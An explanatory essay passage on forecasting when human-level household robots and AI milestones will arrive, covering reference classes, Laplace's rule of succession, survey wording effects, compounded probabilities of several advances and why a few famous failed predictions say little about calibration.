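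Forecasters who judge the future by current methods tend to be too pessimistic. Holson, for example, thought some of his tasks needed a sense of force, but robots did them using cameras. Researchers in the 2022 survey made the same error more broadly. They knew the existing language models well but failed to predict what ChatGPT would do three months later.

The choice of reference class can change a forecast by decades. Self-driving cars took 25 years to go from Navlab's trip to driverless rides for the public. If household robots took as long after their impressive demonstrations in December 2025, they would arrive in 2050. Language models took about five and a half years to go from the key paper to ChatGPT. On that schedule, household robots would arrive in mid-2031.

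A simple formula called Laplace's rule of succession has the same weakness. If an event has not happened in n years, the rule gives the chance that it will happen in the next m years as

P = m / (n + m + 1)

Human-level robots have failed to appear in the 61 years since Simon's prediction in 1965, so Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that they will appear in the next five at 5/67, or about 7%. If the count starts in 2023, when Google announced the model that set off the current interest in robot learning, the chance is 5/9, or about 56%. The rule treats every year alike and doesn't show which starting point is better.

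Forecasters should not ignore simple rules, however. In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat either a program that assumed nothing would change or one that extended current trends. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate but still did not beat trend extrapolation. Alexander reports that Metaculus forecasts do beat Laplace's rule, though by less on AI questions than on questions in general.

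The effect of question wording has the best experimental evidence. In the 2016 survey, as in the 2023 one, researchers expected automating every occupation to take much longer than automating every task, with even-chance dates 122 and 45 years away. Researchers asked when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task gave a median of 40 years, but those asked for the probability 40 years ahead gave a median of only 30%. These differences come from the questions, since the technology was the same in each case.

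### Five steps at 70% each

Many forecasts depend on several things all going well. Suppose human-level household robots require five advances by 2031: enough training data, durable hands, practice without human help, reliability over long jobs and the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks. Someone who gives each advance a 70% chance may feel that the whole project is likely to succeed. But if the advances are independent, the chance that all five happen is

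0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

If five advances each have a 70% chance and are independent, the chance of all five is 17%. They probably aren't independent, though, since a better training method could help with most of them. Suppose there is an even chance of such a method, and that each advance has a 90% chance with it and a 50% chance without it. Each advance still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of all five rises to 31% (0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.5⁵). If the five always succeeded or failed together, it would be 70%.

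Forecasters can make the opposite mistake and underestimate the chance of success by listing steps that aren't necessary. If robots could do the work with simple grippers, they wouldn't need durable hands, and the chance would rise from 17% to 24% even if the other four advances were still independent.

### What a few famous failures can show

A well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen, and the rest should not. If they gave five inventions a 20% chance each, we would expect about four of them never to appear.

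Calibration is hard to measure with few forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated person makes ten independent forecasts at 70%, there is a 15% chance that five or fewer will come true. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 170 forecasts to tell whether events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time or only 60%. Even the 2016 survey is too small for this, because Rethink Priorities had only seven milestones to check at the 50% level and one at the 90% level.

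Famous failures are an even worse sample, because people remember them for being wrong. Simon's prediction is well known, but few people remember that respondents to the 2016 survey correctly expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2023. Simon also gave no probability, so we can't tell from his error whether he was slightly or very overconfident. To measure calibration, someone would have to collect every forecast a group made, with probabilities, before knowing the results.

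The State of AI Report comes closer to a fair sample because its team publishes and grades all its predictions. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 missed. The team says many of the misses were wrong about timing more than direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this happened later. The team grades its own work and doesn't give probabilities, so this record can't measure calibration either.

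### What this record justifies

Simon's failure is not a good reason to dismiss the claim about humanoids, because AI has recently surprised researchers often enough that a very low probability would need stronger support than a list of old mistakes. But someone who gives a firm date for capable robots should expect it to slip, especially if it depends on skilled hands, factories or reliable work in homes. The date forecast in 2016 for folding laundry as fast as a shop employee passed almost five years ago.

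Forecasts about reasoning should be adjusted the other way, toward earlier dates, because AI programs have repeatedly passed difficult tests sooner than experts expected, though those tests are narrower than real work. Correctly predicting next year's test scores also doesn't show that a forecaster is right about 2031. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the next year's results about as well as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risks.

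Forecasts about self-teaching have very little track record. The closest ones in the 2016 survey were about computer games. Researchers who named a year gave AI an even chance of beating human novices by 2021 at half of a set of Atari games after only 20 minutes of practice. Rethink Priorities found that this had not happened by February 2023, although AI had long been able to win many of the same games after hundreds of hours of practice. One missed milestone can't establish a pattern, but it is a reason to make separate forecasts of how fast robots will learn and how well they will perform after training.
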